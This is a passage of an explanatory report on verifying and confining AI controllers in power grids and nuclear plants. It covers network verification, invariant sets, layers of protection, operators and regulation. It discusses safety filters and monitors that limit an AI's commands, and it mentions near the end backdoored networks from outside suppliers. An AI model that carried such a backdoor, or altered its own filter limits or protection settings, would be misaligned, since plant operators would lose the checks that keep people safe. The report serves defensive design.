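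The network on the plant must also be the one that the engineers verified. Engineers often store a network's weights with fewer digits so that it fits on a small computer. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, calculate how such rounding can affect a network's output. In one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, they allowed every weight to shift by up to 0.2% of the layer's range, the error from rounding to 8 bits. They proved that the network would still classify 69 of 100 images correctly, while an earlier method could prove this for only 13. The result for the other 31 is unknown. Their method does not yet cover rounding in the arithmetic itself.

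### Networks that compute power flows

Grid operators regularly solve the *optimal power flow* problem to find the cheapest generation that meets demand within the limits on voltages, lines and generators. The calculation is slow for alternating current, so researchers train neural networks to imitate it. If a neural network's output goes straight to the generators, an error in that output can break a limit.

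*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method for proving how large such errors can get and applied it to grids with up to 300 connection points. The proven worst cases were up to ten times as bad as the worst that conventional methods had found. They occurred at the edges of the range of training inputs, and training the neural network on a wider range than it would receive in use reduced them.

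Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, extended verification to grids with 57 to 793 connection points. They used α,β-CROWN to bound the worst violation of each limit for any combination of loads in a given range. Each run only checks whether a proposed bound holds, so they run the tool repeatedly to tighten the bound. If it proves that a voltage never exceeds its limit by more than 4%, they test 2%. If the 2% test finds a counterexample or runs out of time, they try 3%, and so on. A timeout can make the final bound too high but never too low.

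The training also used a fast version of the bounds to penalize the network for violations that could occur anywhere in the range, not only at the training examples. This cut the proven worst-case violations of generator power limits by at least 55% in the networks that predict generator settings. All the networks came within 4.2% of the best possible cost, and the slowest was about 40 times faster than the conventional solver.

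Verification in this work proves how badly a neural network could violate a limit, which is weaker than proving that it never will. For the networks that predict generator settings, the proven worst violation of generator voltage limits was zero on the grid with 118 connection points, but up to 0.1 per unit on other grids. That is 10% of the intended voltage, beyond a permitted range that often extends only 5% either side, so an operator would still need a filter.

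The neural network's design also determines what engineers can verify. If the network predicts only generator settings, an ordinary power-flow solver has to calculate the remaining voltages and the line loads. α,β-CROWN can't analyze the solver's repeated calculations, so the limits on those voltages and loads stay unverified. A network that predicts every voltage avoids the solver, but its predictions may not quite match the actual demand at each point on the grid.

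These neural networks are small. The largest has 750 hidden neurons and fewer than a million parameters, compared with seven billion for the Illinois language model. Work from 2026 extends verification to other kinds of neural network. Tumlin and colleagues verify graph neural networks, whose structure follows the lines of the grid, but their test grid has only 24 connection points, while a national grid has thousands. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) bounds how much one network's output can change when its inputs change, and repeats the calculation for each contingency, such as the loss of a line. This matters for the N−1 rule because a proof for the intact grid does not cover contingencies.

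### An invariant set for a finished controller

A power-flow neural network gives one answer at a time, so a bound on its output may be enough to verify it. A controller's commands also change the states it will meet next, so proving that the controller is safe on its own requires finding a set of states that the controller and plant together never leave.

In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) look for a safe operating set for a controller that is already finished. Their example is a regulator that receives a controller from a supplier and can't retrain it to make the safety proof easier. They tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning on a discretised plant, a program that calculates the plant's state only at fixed intervals and holds each command constant in between. Training on a physical machine would take millions of trial commands, which could wear it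 out.

Proving that a set is invariant for a discretised plant requires checking only one time step. If every state in the set leads to another state in the set, a plant that starts in the set never leaves it. α,β-CROWN can check that step by treating the plant and controller as a single function, but it accepts only a box of starting states. The invariant set of a swinging pendulum is unlikely to be a box, because the speeds from which the controller can recover depend on the angle.

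Song and colleagues therefore train a second network to change the coordinates. It is invertible, so each state has exactly one counterpart in the new coordinates. They take the box where every new coordinate is between −1 and 1, and train the second network until states that start in the box stay in it for three steps. The training concentrates on states at the surface of the box, states that a search finds most likely to escape, and states that caused trouble earlier. Then α,β-CROWN checks the box. If the box passes, the matching curved shape in the original coordinates is a proven invariant set. If the tool finds an escape or can't decide, the method reports failure.

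Tests of the method covered 45 controllers for three textbook systems: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically.

| System | State variables | Sets found | Size, as a share of the box that experts preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 of 20 | 52 to 73% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 20 of 20 | 3.7 to 150% |
| Aircraft | 6 | 5 of 5 | 0.016 to 0.025% |

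An existing method found no set for any of the 45. That method normally adjusts the controller and the set together, but Song and colleagues had to keep the controller fixed, which put the method at a disadvantage in the comparison.

The sets for the aircraft extend about as far as the experts wanted in several variables, but on average each fills only about 0.3% of the smallest box around it. An aircraft with every variable within the set's range would therefore almost certainly still be outside the set. A monitor could not use a list of minimum and maximum values and would have to run the coordinate-changing network on every measurement.

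The proof covers only the moments when the program calculates the state, but a real machine's state also changes between them. Song and colleagues therefore enlarge the set by the furthest the state can move in one interval, then check that the enlarged set contains no unsafe state. If the limit is 600 °C and a vessel's temperature can change by at most 2 °C in one interval, a set that extends to 597 °C passes the check and one that extends to 599 °C fails. Shorter intervals require less enlargement. The paper describes this step but does not calculate the enlargement needed for its test systems.

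The result is still impressive for controllers that nobody designed to be verified. But the plant models contain no disturbances, so the sets are invariant but not robust, and a sudden change in load could push a real generator out of such a set. None of the systems is energy equipment. Six state variables is about the size of Tabas and Zhang's nine-point grid.

### How long a test has to run

When proof isn't possible, engineers can run the system and count failures. The 3 ÷ n rule given earlier for commands also applies to hours of operation. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failures in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3.

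Demonstrating a failure rate below one in ten million hours would require 30 million hours of operation without a failure, or about 3,400 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 5,400 years. A hundred identical turbines running in parallel could accumulate the 30 million hours in 34 years, but only if nobody retrained the controller during that time.

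A thousand computers, each simulating the plant a thousand times faster than real time, could complete the required hours in little more than a day. But the evidence would cover only the simulator and the disturbances its programmers chose, and would not show whether the real plant matches the model.

Verifying safety is far easier when the task is divided between the AI and a separate protection system. Suppose the AI causes a dangerous situation less than once in 10,000 hours, and the protection system fails less than once in 1,000 such situations. Accidents then happen less than once in ten million hours. To check these rates, engineers could test the AI for 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, and the protection system in 3,000 simulated emergencies. The calculation is wrong if a single fault, such as one in a shared sensor, can cause both failures.

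Random tests also tend to miss the worst inputs. Venzke and colleagues found the largest errors at the edges of the input ranges, but if ten loads vary independently, the chance that all ten are in the top tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion. Real loads rise and fall together, so the true chance is higher, but Giraud and colleagues warn that a test set can miss the rare inputs with the most severe violations. Deliberately searching for bad inputs finds more failures than random testing, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

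The tool by Tumlin and colleagues has a sampling mode for networks that are too large for exact analysis. If an engineer draws 999 random inputs and records the largest error, a new input drawn in the same way has at most a one in 1,000 chance of producing a larger error. This holds for a network of any size. But the guarantee is an average over similar inputs, so it does not cover emergencies, when inputs differ from the usual ones.

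### A simulated reactor controller

In *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, Ibrahim and Lim (2025) propose replacing long random tests with a few severe ones that a regulator can replay exactly. They used reinforcement learning to train a controller that moves the steam valve of a simulated nuclear plant so that the plant's output follows the needs of the grid. They compared it with two conventional controllers that they had tuned carefully by computer.

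Each controller ran through eight fixed ten-minute scenarios, including a sudden load increase, sensor noise and a series of faults. It passed a scenario only if the fuel never exceeded 1,500 °C, the rotor never ran more than 10% above its normal speed, and the grid frequency never left its accepted range, with a trip at 49 Hz. It also had to meet a stricter rotor limit of 5% above normal speed and reach set values on two scores, one for the severity of the disturbance and one for how well output followed demand. The average overall score across the scenarios had to be at least 0.90.

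Ibrahim and Lim report that the learned controller passed every scenario, while the conventional controllers failed some of the hardest ones. The learned controller also moved the valve less. Because the scenarios are fixed, anyone with the program can repeat a run and get the same result, and the effect of a change in the controller shows up immediately.

However, a repeatable run does not show that the controller is reliable. The main conclusions rest on one run of each of the eight scenarios, 80 simulated minutes in all. Even if those scenarios had been a random sample of the conditions the plant will face, eight passes would show with 95% confidence only that the controller fails in fewer than 31% of cases. The sudden load increase was also mild, at 24 MW for a plant producing 600 MW.

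A supplementary check with three random seeds weakens the result further. The learned controller's average score was about 0.95 at full power but only 0.78 at 80% power, below the study's threshold of 0.90. The paper nevertheless concludes that the controller passed at both levels.

The simulation also tests less than the pass criteria suggest. Ibrahim and Lim set the reactor's temperature feedback to zero to isolate the controller's behaviour. In their equations, the valve then has no effect on the reactor's power or fuel temperature, so nothing the controller did could have broken the fuel limit. The simulated grid runs at 60 Hz, but the trip is set at 49 Hz, which would be normal on a 50 Hz grid. On a 60 Hz grid, a real turbine would disconnect long before the frequency fell that far. These are problems with the claims about the model and the limits, and more runs would not reveal them.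 The paper lists temperature feedback, a more realistic grid and tests with physical control hardware as future work.

### Safeguarded AI

The most ambitious plan for replacing tests with proofs came from the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, which Dalrymple (2025) wrote while directing the programme, describes the plan. Experts, with help from AI, would write a mathematical model of a specific power grid and turn requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations. A powerful AI system would then produce a smaller controller for that grid and a proof that the controller's actions keep every quantity within bounds in all conditions the model allows.

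A separate program would check the proof before anyone installed the controller, so nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the proof. The same applies to a neural network that proposes a barrier function. After installation, operators would monitor whether the real grid still behaves as the model assumes.

The programme has since moved away from grids. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so paying a special team to develop the necessary AI skills no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, though existing projects will run to their scheduled end. One of the programme's grid projects, PSAL Oxford's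 *ARIA SAGEflex*, aims to use several learning agents to coordinate small flexible devices at the edge of the grid. According to its description, the industry is reluctant to adopt such agents because they lack safety guarantees.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, made cybersecurity its initial focus in the plan of May 2026. A later version of the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will then attack the software. This work could still help energy companies, since Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and other infrastructure now use. Such work would support the claim that nobody can bypass the software, but not the claim that a learned controller keeps a grid stable. Energy remains on Ammann's list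 of later applications, and the programme ends in 2027.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Dalrymple argues against relying on tests because they cover a tiny fraction of possible situations, each repair may introduce a new fault, and no number of successes shows what will happen in an untested case. One such case might be a transformer that overheats in a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. The number of possible situations supports this argument, but a proof would cover the heatwave only if the model included the effect of heat on transformers, and an engineer who had thought of that effect could also have tested it. The advantage of a proof over tests is that it covers every combination of the conditions in the model, including those nobody thought to combine.

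*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) argues that using verification to decide which networks to adopt takes too much computation and is too pessimistic, because it focuses on the worst case. It notes that networks for scheduling generators can be within 1% of the best cost on average, while their worst results are orders of magnitude further away. It proposes combining the network with a conventional solver, which provides the guarantees. This is a good approach when there is time to run the solver, as there is in scheduling. A controller that must act within milliseconds needs either a proof in advance or a very fast filter.

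A more serious objection is that the model may not match the real system, as the Iberian blackout illustrates. A proof in early 2025 that a controller would keep the Spanish grid stable might have assumed that every plant stays connected up to the voltage the rules require. The reasoning could have been flawless, but the assumption was false because some plants were set to disconnect at a lower voltage. Dalrymple relies on monitoring to catch such differences, but a wrong protection setting doesn't affect any reading until the plant disconnects. Inspecting the settings would have found the error.

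A proof also can't correct a bad specification. Thomas traced most software-related accidents to flawed requirements, and a program can fully meet a flawed requirement. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and therefore funds tools to help people examine them. Faster proofs may make that review harder if they lead to more specifications than people have time to read.

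Ammann also concedes that it may not be tractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. One alternative is to have a small program check a *neural certificate*, such as a learned barrier function. Another is to certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as a combined system, as in Simplex, so that the proof need not cover the main controller's network.

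## How restrictions combine with other safeguards

Even a verified filter can fail, because a cable comes loose or the plant no longer matches its model. Owners of dangerous equipment therefore put several safeguards around each hazard, so that one can work when another fails. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. The heated vessel described earlier could have six layers, listed here from the inside out:

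| Layer | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant design | A smaller charge of reacting material | Any control error, because less heat is available | Hazards unrelated to heat, such as corrosion |
| Ordinary control | A conventional loop that holds the temperature steady | Everyday disturbances | Large disturbances and its own faults |
| The AI's safety filter | Refusal of commands that leave the safe set | Unsafe commands from the AI | Wrong readings, model errors and broken equipment |
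| Alarms and operators | A person who hears an alarm and cuts the heat | Slow problems, including some that no engineer foresaw | Fast changes and problems that set off no alarm |
| Protection system | A separate trip that cuts the heat and starts full cooling | Temperatures above its setting, whatever the cause | Quantities it does not measure, and its own hidden faults |
| Physical relief or containment | A relief valve and a strong enclosure | Excess pressure after every other layer has failed | Metal already weakened by heat, or a blocked valve |

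The outer layers cover more causes but are more disruptive. Refusing a command may disrupt nothing, while a trip stops production and an open relief valve releases the vessel's contents.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes trips, which act once a reading has passed a set point, from interlocks, which stop an operator or control system from taking an action that could start a hazard. An AI's safety filter does the same job as an interlock. Interlocks release by themselves when conditions allow, but HSE advises against designing trips to reset themselves unless there is a good reason. An AI should therefore not be able to restart a plant that the protection system has shut down.

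Making an AI more accurate does not replace these layers. The textbook chapter *Safety* borrows an example from Nancy Leveson, in which engineers thicken the walls of a gas tank. The tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure and with a more violent explosion. A relief valve would keep the pressure from getting that high, even with thinner walls. Improving a network's accuracy similarly makes mistakes rarer, but each can still do as much harm as before.

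### Multiplying the layers

*Layer of protection analysis* estimates how often an accident gets past all the safeguards. Analysts start with the number of upsets a year, meaning events that would cause an accident if nothing stopped them, and multiply it by the fraction that each layer misses. Suppose a plant with a conventional controller has an upset once in ten years, its operator misses one in ten, and its protection system fails one time in a hundred:

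0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years

An AI that causes an upset every year makes accidents ten times as frequent. An independent filter that misses one upset in ten restores the original figure:

| Arrangement | Upsets a year | Filter misses | Operator misses | Protection fails | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.1 | no filter | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 years |
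| AI without a filter | 1 | no filter | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| AI with a filter | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 years |

The figures are illustrative, but the one for the conventional controller is close to the best analysts may assume. For a control system without safety status, HSE does not allow them to assume a rate lower than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An owner who wanted to claim a lower rate for an AI would have to treat it as safety equipment, which confinement is meant to avoid.

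The protection system's figure depends on how often someone tests it. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives the usual formula:

average chance of failure = rate of hidden dangerous faults × time between tests ÷ 2

The division by two is there because a fault stays hidden for half the test interval on average. If a fault develops once in 50 years and the owner tests the system every year, the chance of failure is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or one in a hundred. Testing every two years instead would double the accident rate, even if the AI stayed the same.

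Multiplication also works only if the protection system rarely has to act. If the AI triggered it every week, multiplying would give 52 × 0.01 accidents a year, or about one every two years. But the next trigger would expose a hidden fault within a week, so accidents would happen about as often as the faults, once in 50 years. HSE therefore rates a system that has to act more than once a year by its failures per hour. With one accident in 50 years, the plant would still be 200 times as dangerous as the original one.

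The owner may not be able to claim as much risk reduction for the filter as the table shows. Chambers explains that under the process industry's standard, an ordinary control system used as a protective layer can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of less than ten. If the filter runs as part of that system, the owner can claim at most that it stops just under nine upsets in ten, however well it performs in tests. To claim more, the owner has to build and maintain the filter as safety equipment.

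### Faults that defeat several layers

The multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is a single fault that disables several of them. Suppose the AI, the filter, the operator's display and the protection system all use the same thermometer, and it sticks at a low reading once in 100 years. No layer then reacts, so this fault alone causes an accident once in 100 years, a hundred times the rate in the table.

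Giving the protection system its own thermometer solves most of the problem. The stuck thermometer still makes both the filter and the operator fail, but the protection system now fails in only one of a hundred such cases. This adds 0.0001 accidents a year to the original 0.0001, for a total of 0.0002, or one accident every 5,000 years.

The harm from a shared plant model is less visible. Engineers may train the AI in a simulator that overstates the cooling and then use the same simulator in the filter. If half of the AI's upsets come from that error and the filter misses all of those, it misses 55% of all upsets instead of 10%, and the accident rate rises to one in about 1,800 years. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar weakness in self-driving cars whose safety system relies on the main AI's picture of the road. If the AI fails to detect a pedestrian, the safety system can't protect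 that person.

If the inner layers share a computer, a single crash can disable them all. Suppose the computer crashes once in ten years with the heater on, and the filter and alarm display stop working too. Only the protection system remains, and if it fails one time in 100, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one accident in 1,000 years.

Layers can also share power, compressed air, cooling water or maintenance staff. HSE counts every supply that a protection system needs as part of that system. Losing a supply matters most when protection requires continued action. For example, a blackout stops an electric pump from supplying cold water, but it doesn't prevent a heater from shutting off. A technician who calibrates two separate thermometers against the same faulty instrument can make both read low.

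Another reason Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying failure rates simplistic is that some situations are hard for any system to interpret, so even layers with different designs may fail in the same ones. They have little doubt that diverse layers generally improve reliability, but the gain from a particular combination is difficult to show. Adelard is similarly cautious about using several AI systems trained on different subsets of the data, because the effect of such variations is unpredictable and they don't correct a wrong requirement or bad data that all the systems share. A conventional trip with its own sensor is usually a better second layer than another network.

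### What the safety case has to argue

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a plant's safeguards together make it safe enough. It starts from a main claim, such as "the vessel will burst less than once in 10,000 years", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence, though the available evidence is different when an AI controls the equipment.

Engineers can examine the design of a conventional controller and show that it probably contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours is only about even, but if they were already 95% confident that the design had no faults, the same record makes another 10n hours without failure likely. Nobody can examine a large neural network this way, so a year without an upset gives only about even odds of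 a second year without one.

Adelard therefore expects owners to justify the whole system rather than the AI alone, and gives three claims that they might make:

- A failure of the AI is tolerable, because wrong outputs do not lead to a hazard.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people prevent it.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but using it prevents or reduces greater risks.

One AI may need all three. If a grid battery's controller charges when electricity is expensive, the owner only loses money, which is tolerable. If it commands too much current, the filter and protection system must prevent a fire. If it also disconnects cells that seem about to fail, it may occasionally cut off supply needlessly but prevent more fires than the old controller did.

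The claim about greater risks requires the most evidence about the AI itself. Suppose a plant has 0.3 upsets a year, and an AI would prevent two thirds of them but cause 0.05 new ones, halving the total to 0.15. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the AI causes fewer than 0.05 upsets a year takes about 60 years of operation without an upset caused by the AI. Twenty identical plants could accumulate those 60 years in three if nobody retrained the network. Adelard considers an AI with only marginal benefits on some inputs unlikely to pass, particularly if it adds significant new hazards. A controller that only saves fuel reduces few other risks, so its owner will usually have to show that its failures are tolerable or that other layers stop them. Showing this is easiest in a plant with its own protection system, as in Winther and Fredriksen's preferred design, because much of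 the existing safety case can stay as it is.

A safety case is also useful after approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), written for the UK government, recommends that safety cases go back to being documents for the operator's own use rather than a paper exercise for the regulator. For an AI-controlled plant, the safety case would then list assumptions that staff can check, such as "the protection system has its own thermometer" or "the filter stops a command within one second".

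### How much protection is enough

An owner can always add another layer of protection but has to stop somewhere. In the UK, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, an owner compares the sacrifice a safety measure requires, in money, time and trouble, with the harm it would prevent. The owner may reject the measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Savings to the owner, such as avoided damage to the plant, are subtracted from the sacrifice.

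Suppose an accident at an AI-controlled plant would cause £40 million of damage to the plant and, by analysts' valuation, £60 million of harm to people. One filter costs £50,000 a year and cuts the accident rate from one in 1,000 years to one in 10,000. A second, fully independent filter at the same price would cut it to one in 100,000.

| Per year | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents avoided | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |
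| Cost | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Plant damage avoided | £36,000 | £3,600 |
| Net sacrifice | £14,000 | £46,400 |
| Harm to people avoided | £54,000 | £5,400 |

The first filter is clearly required because its benefit exceeds its cost. For the second, the sacrifice is almost nine times the benefit, and people could disagree about whether that is "grossly disproportionate". The government plans to define the term in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

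Like the first filter, leaving out the AI would bring the accident rate back to one in 10,000 years, but it would lose the AI's savings. If those savings are small, keeping the old controller may be the simplest way to meet the test.

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, point out that a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be high. In the nuclear industry, the owner normally has to show that the risk also falls within numerical limits.

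### People as a safety layer

The assumption that an operator misses one upset in ten comes from engineering practice. HSE treats it as typical for a well-designed system, and allows one in a hundred at best, when the owner has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Using the lower figure cuts the calculated accident rate by a factor of ten, so the temptation to be optimistic is strong. Chambers, who assessed such calculations for HSE, reports that companies often took human error rates from unrelated situations and rarely analysed the actual task.

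An operator counts as a separate layer only if they can detect the problem, decide what to do and do it without relying on another layer. Chambers explains that HSE would not count an operator who depends on the control system's own sensor and alarm, has other demands on their time, or acts through a valve belonging to another protective layer. Many people who supervise an AI would fail this test because they watch the AI's readings on the AI's own screen. If the operator does not count, the plant with an AI and a filter goes back to one accident in 1,000 years.

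The fuel depot at Buncefield in England, which exploded in 2005 after a tank overflowed, shows the danger of relying on operators both to control a process and to catch errors. Chambers notes that tank filling there relied on operators for both before the accident. Afterwards, it also had an electromechanical final layer of protection.

Time limits human intervention more firmly than skill does. At the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in 2010, staff did not properly finish switching control-rod movement from automatic to manual. Mascherona and colleagues report that reactor power rose excessively within about 40 seconds. In the Iberian blackout, the peninsula began to lose synchronism with the European grid 22 seconds after the transformer trip near Granada. An operator who needed two minutes to understand an alarm would have been too late in both cases.

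Mascherona and colleagues regard the handover from AI to operator as one of the main obstacles to safe automation of reactors. They used STPA to identify ways it could fail. The AI may ask for help too late or stop monitoring before the operator is ready. The operator may take over without understanding the plant's state, or keep watching a warning when it is time to act. Their list is a good basis for designing alarms and drills, but it does not show how often each failure happens.

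Even when there is time, the workload can be too high. One fault in a large plant can set off hundreds of alarms, and HSE advises designers to filter and rank them so that operators never receive more than they can act on. Routine approvals add up too. Reviewers at California's grid operator make the final decision on more than 500 outage requests a day. At two minutes each, these requests would take nearly 17 hours, so checking every one carefully would require at least two people who do little else.

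Bloomfield and Rushby note that supervisors also tend to either trust automation completely or ignore it. According to Adelard, supervisors who see an AI do well on easy cases come to trust it on hard ones, where it may not deserve that trust, while those who see many false alarms learn to ignore real ones. An operator may also have no sign that a plausible command is wrong.

Relying on an AI can also erode operators' ability to take over from it. Adelard warns of this deskilling but doesn't measure how fast it happens, so owners must do so themselves. They can make the AI fail without warning on a training simulator, then record how long each operator takes to regain control and how often they fail to. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 30 successful drills in a row support a failure rate below one in ten, and 300 support a rate below one in a hundred. A crew that practises once a month would need two and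 a half years to complete 30 drills and 25 years to complete 300. Without such records, the cautious choice is to give the operator no credit for handling upsets that require manual control.

### Keeping the restrictions valid after a change

All these figures apply to one version of the plant and its software. When conventional software changes, engineers can usually work out which parts are affected and repeat only the relevant tests. Adelard warns that this doesn't work for a neural network, because even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter the result. Any change to the data, the network's design or the training process is therefore likely to require a full retest. Owners also need to record the data, training process and network used for each version so that they can tell which test results apply to it.

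The safe set survives retraining, but a change to the equipment usually affects more of the safety argument:

| Change | What stays valid | What engineers must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained AI | Safe set, filter proof and protection settings | All tests of the AI, and estimates of how often it causes upsets and how many the filter misses |
| Smaller cooling pump | The steel's temperature limit | Safe set, filter and protection settings, tests of the AI and the fallback controller, and operator drills |
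| Different thermometer | The steel's temperature limit | Error margins, alarm and trip settings, and tests of the AI with the new readings |
| New filter software | Safe set and protection settings | Proof or tests of the program, its speed and its connections |

Engineers can easily overlook the filter's miss rate after retraining the network. If they estimated it from the old network's mistakes, the estimate may be wrong for the new one, which can make different mistakes. They can test the filter directly by sending it unsafe commands. *Safety* suggests deliberately feeding wrong predictions to a running system, so that designers have to make it safe despite them. That would be reckless with a hot vessel, but engineers can temporarily lower the filter's temperature limit and check that it blocks a command that would be harmless even if it got through. This tests the wiring as well as the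 program. Engineers must then restore the old limit and check it, because leaving the test setting in place would be a fault.

Cybersecurity has to keep the layers independent. The accident calculation treats failures as chance events, but an attacker can cause an upset and disable the filter at the same moment. The AI's software should therefore not have permission to change the filter's limits, the protection settings or the event records. The filter and protection system also need separate passwords and, where possible, separate networks. Before loading a new neural network, the plant's computer should check its digital signature to confirm that it is the version the engineers tested.

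A signature does not help if the tested version already contains a flaw. Adelard notes that owners often start from a network trained by another company, without knowing where all its code and data came from. Such a network may contain a *backdoor*, an accidental or deliberate flaw that makes it behave wrongly only in particular circumstances, which ordinary tests will probably never reproduce. A filter that checks every command can still limit the damage, as long as the network's supplier cannot alter the filter.

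Change control also has to include the operators. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the 1989 crash of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, which killed 47 people. A fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke filled the cabin. On the earlier models the pilots knew, the cabin's air came from the right engine, so they shut down the right engine, although several instruments correctly indicated that the fault was in the left. Operators of a modified plant can make the same kind of mistake, so they need to practise taking over the new version before it starts up.

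## What regulators and standards require

Most of the rules that plant owners must follow apply regardless of what controls the plant. Most documents about AI control are voluntary; the main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which treats some AI in energy supply as high-risk. All of these rules and documents leave much of the work of finding safe limits to the owner or supplier.

### Nuclear regulators

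The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC) set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that one regulator's acceptance of an AI system does not commit the others.

The regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. If a failure could seriously affect safety but people have time to check each output, as when an AI helps design a safety system, they want a robust check. If people don't have time to check, as with AI control, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the harm. The regulators also write that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. This makes it hard to rely on the AI working properly,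 so a control application will usually need the more robust system.

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that conventional systems could limit the AI's inputs and outputs, so that trust depends on the whole design instead of the AI. If every output the AI can give is safe, an unexpected failure may do no harm. An owner who limits the AI's commands may still need to limit the equipment's state, as at Darmstadt.

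The regulators also describe how an AI that controls no equipment can affect safety. In their example, an AI analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and puts extra demands on its protection system.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes an order in which the UK nuclear industry could adopt AI. Adelard wrote it for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), but its recommendations are not ONR requirements. The industry would start with AI that has almost no effect on safety, such as software that predicts when parts need replacing. It would then adopt AI with limited control, where hard limits constrain the AI's outputs and conventional monitors detect most failures. AI that is difficult to bound would come later, and only where the plant can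 tolerate a failure, for instance because it has a safe state. Safety-critical AI would come last.

Adelard also ranks AI failures by how easy they are to detect. If a failure has a minor effect on safety, the risk is low when ordinary monitors would notice it and medium when the output is plausible but wrong. If the effect is significant, the risk is medium and high respectively. For example, a command to open a valve fully at low temperature would be easy to catch, while a cooling command that is always 5% too weak might go unnoticed for weeks.

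Adelard expects the first AI systems in low-risk roles within one to five years and more complex ones within three to ten. It judges that the industry is still at the start of the necessary research. Meanwhile, the standard conditions of the site licence require a safety case that identifies the limits necessary for safety, called operating rules, and require the operator to keep the plant within them.

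In the US, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides to see whether they could accommodate AI. It concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient, though some areas might need clarification or more guidance. The technical specifications required by § 50.36 therefore remain the main written limits for an existing US reactor, whether or not it uses AI. In November 2026, the commission's web page on AI described a current project with France and Germany. That project concerns software that analyses written event reports, so it will not settle how to limit what an AI controller can do.

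The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, has explored the regulatory questions using a mock safety case for an AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes two workshops at which regulators, plant operators and technologists examined the case. The results are not binding. Participants suggested tight boundaries to stop an AI from working outside the conditions it was trained on. These boundaries correspond roughly to Adelard's effective region.

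They were more cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. They wanted diverse and redundant barriers for that use, such as a rule-based check or a physics model that has to corroborate the AI's output. This caution matters commercially because running closer to a limit is one of the main ways to make money from AI. Nuclear News reports that the project recommended forming a group to write technical guidance, with AI safety envelopes as a possible topic.

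### Guidance for industrial control

Security agencies from seven countries published voluntary advice for owners of critical infrastructure, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies give examples of AI at each level of a plant's network:

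| Level | Equipment | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance and recommending actions to operators |
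| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data |

The agencies place language models mainly in the business networks, where they work on data exported from the plant. Because such models can produce plausible but false information, the agencies judge that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies do not define a safety decision. Deciding whether to ignore a high-temperature alarm clearly is one, but choosing a turbine's output arguably is not if an independent protection system is in place. The Illinois model, which sets the reactivity of a simulated reactor, would be hard to justify using on a real reactor unless the protection system could handle any command the model gave.

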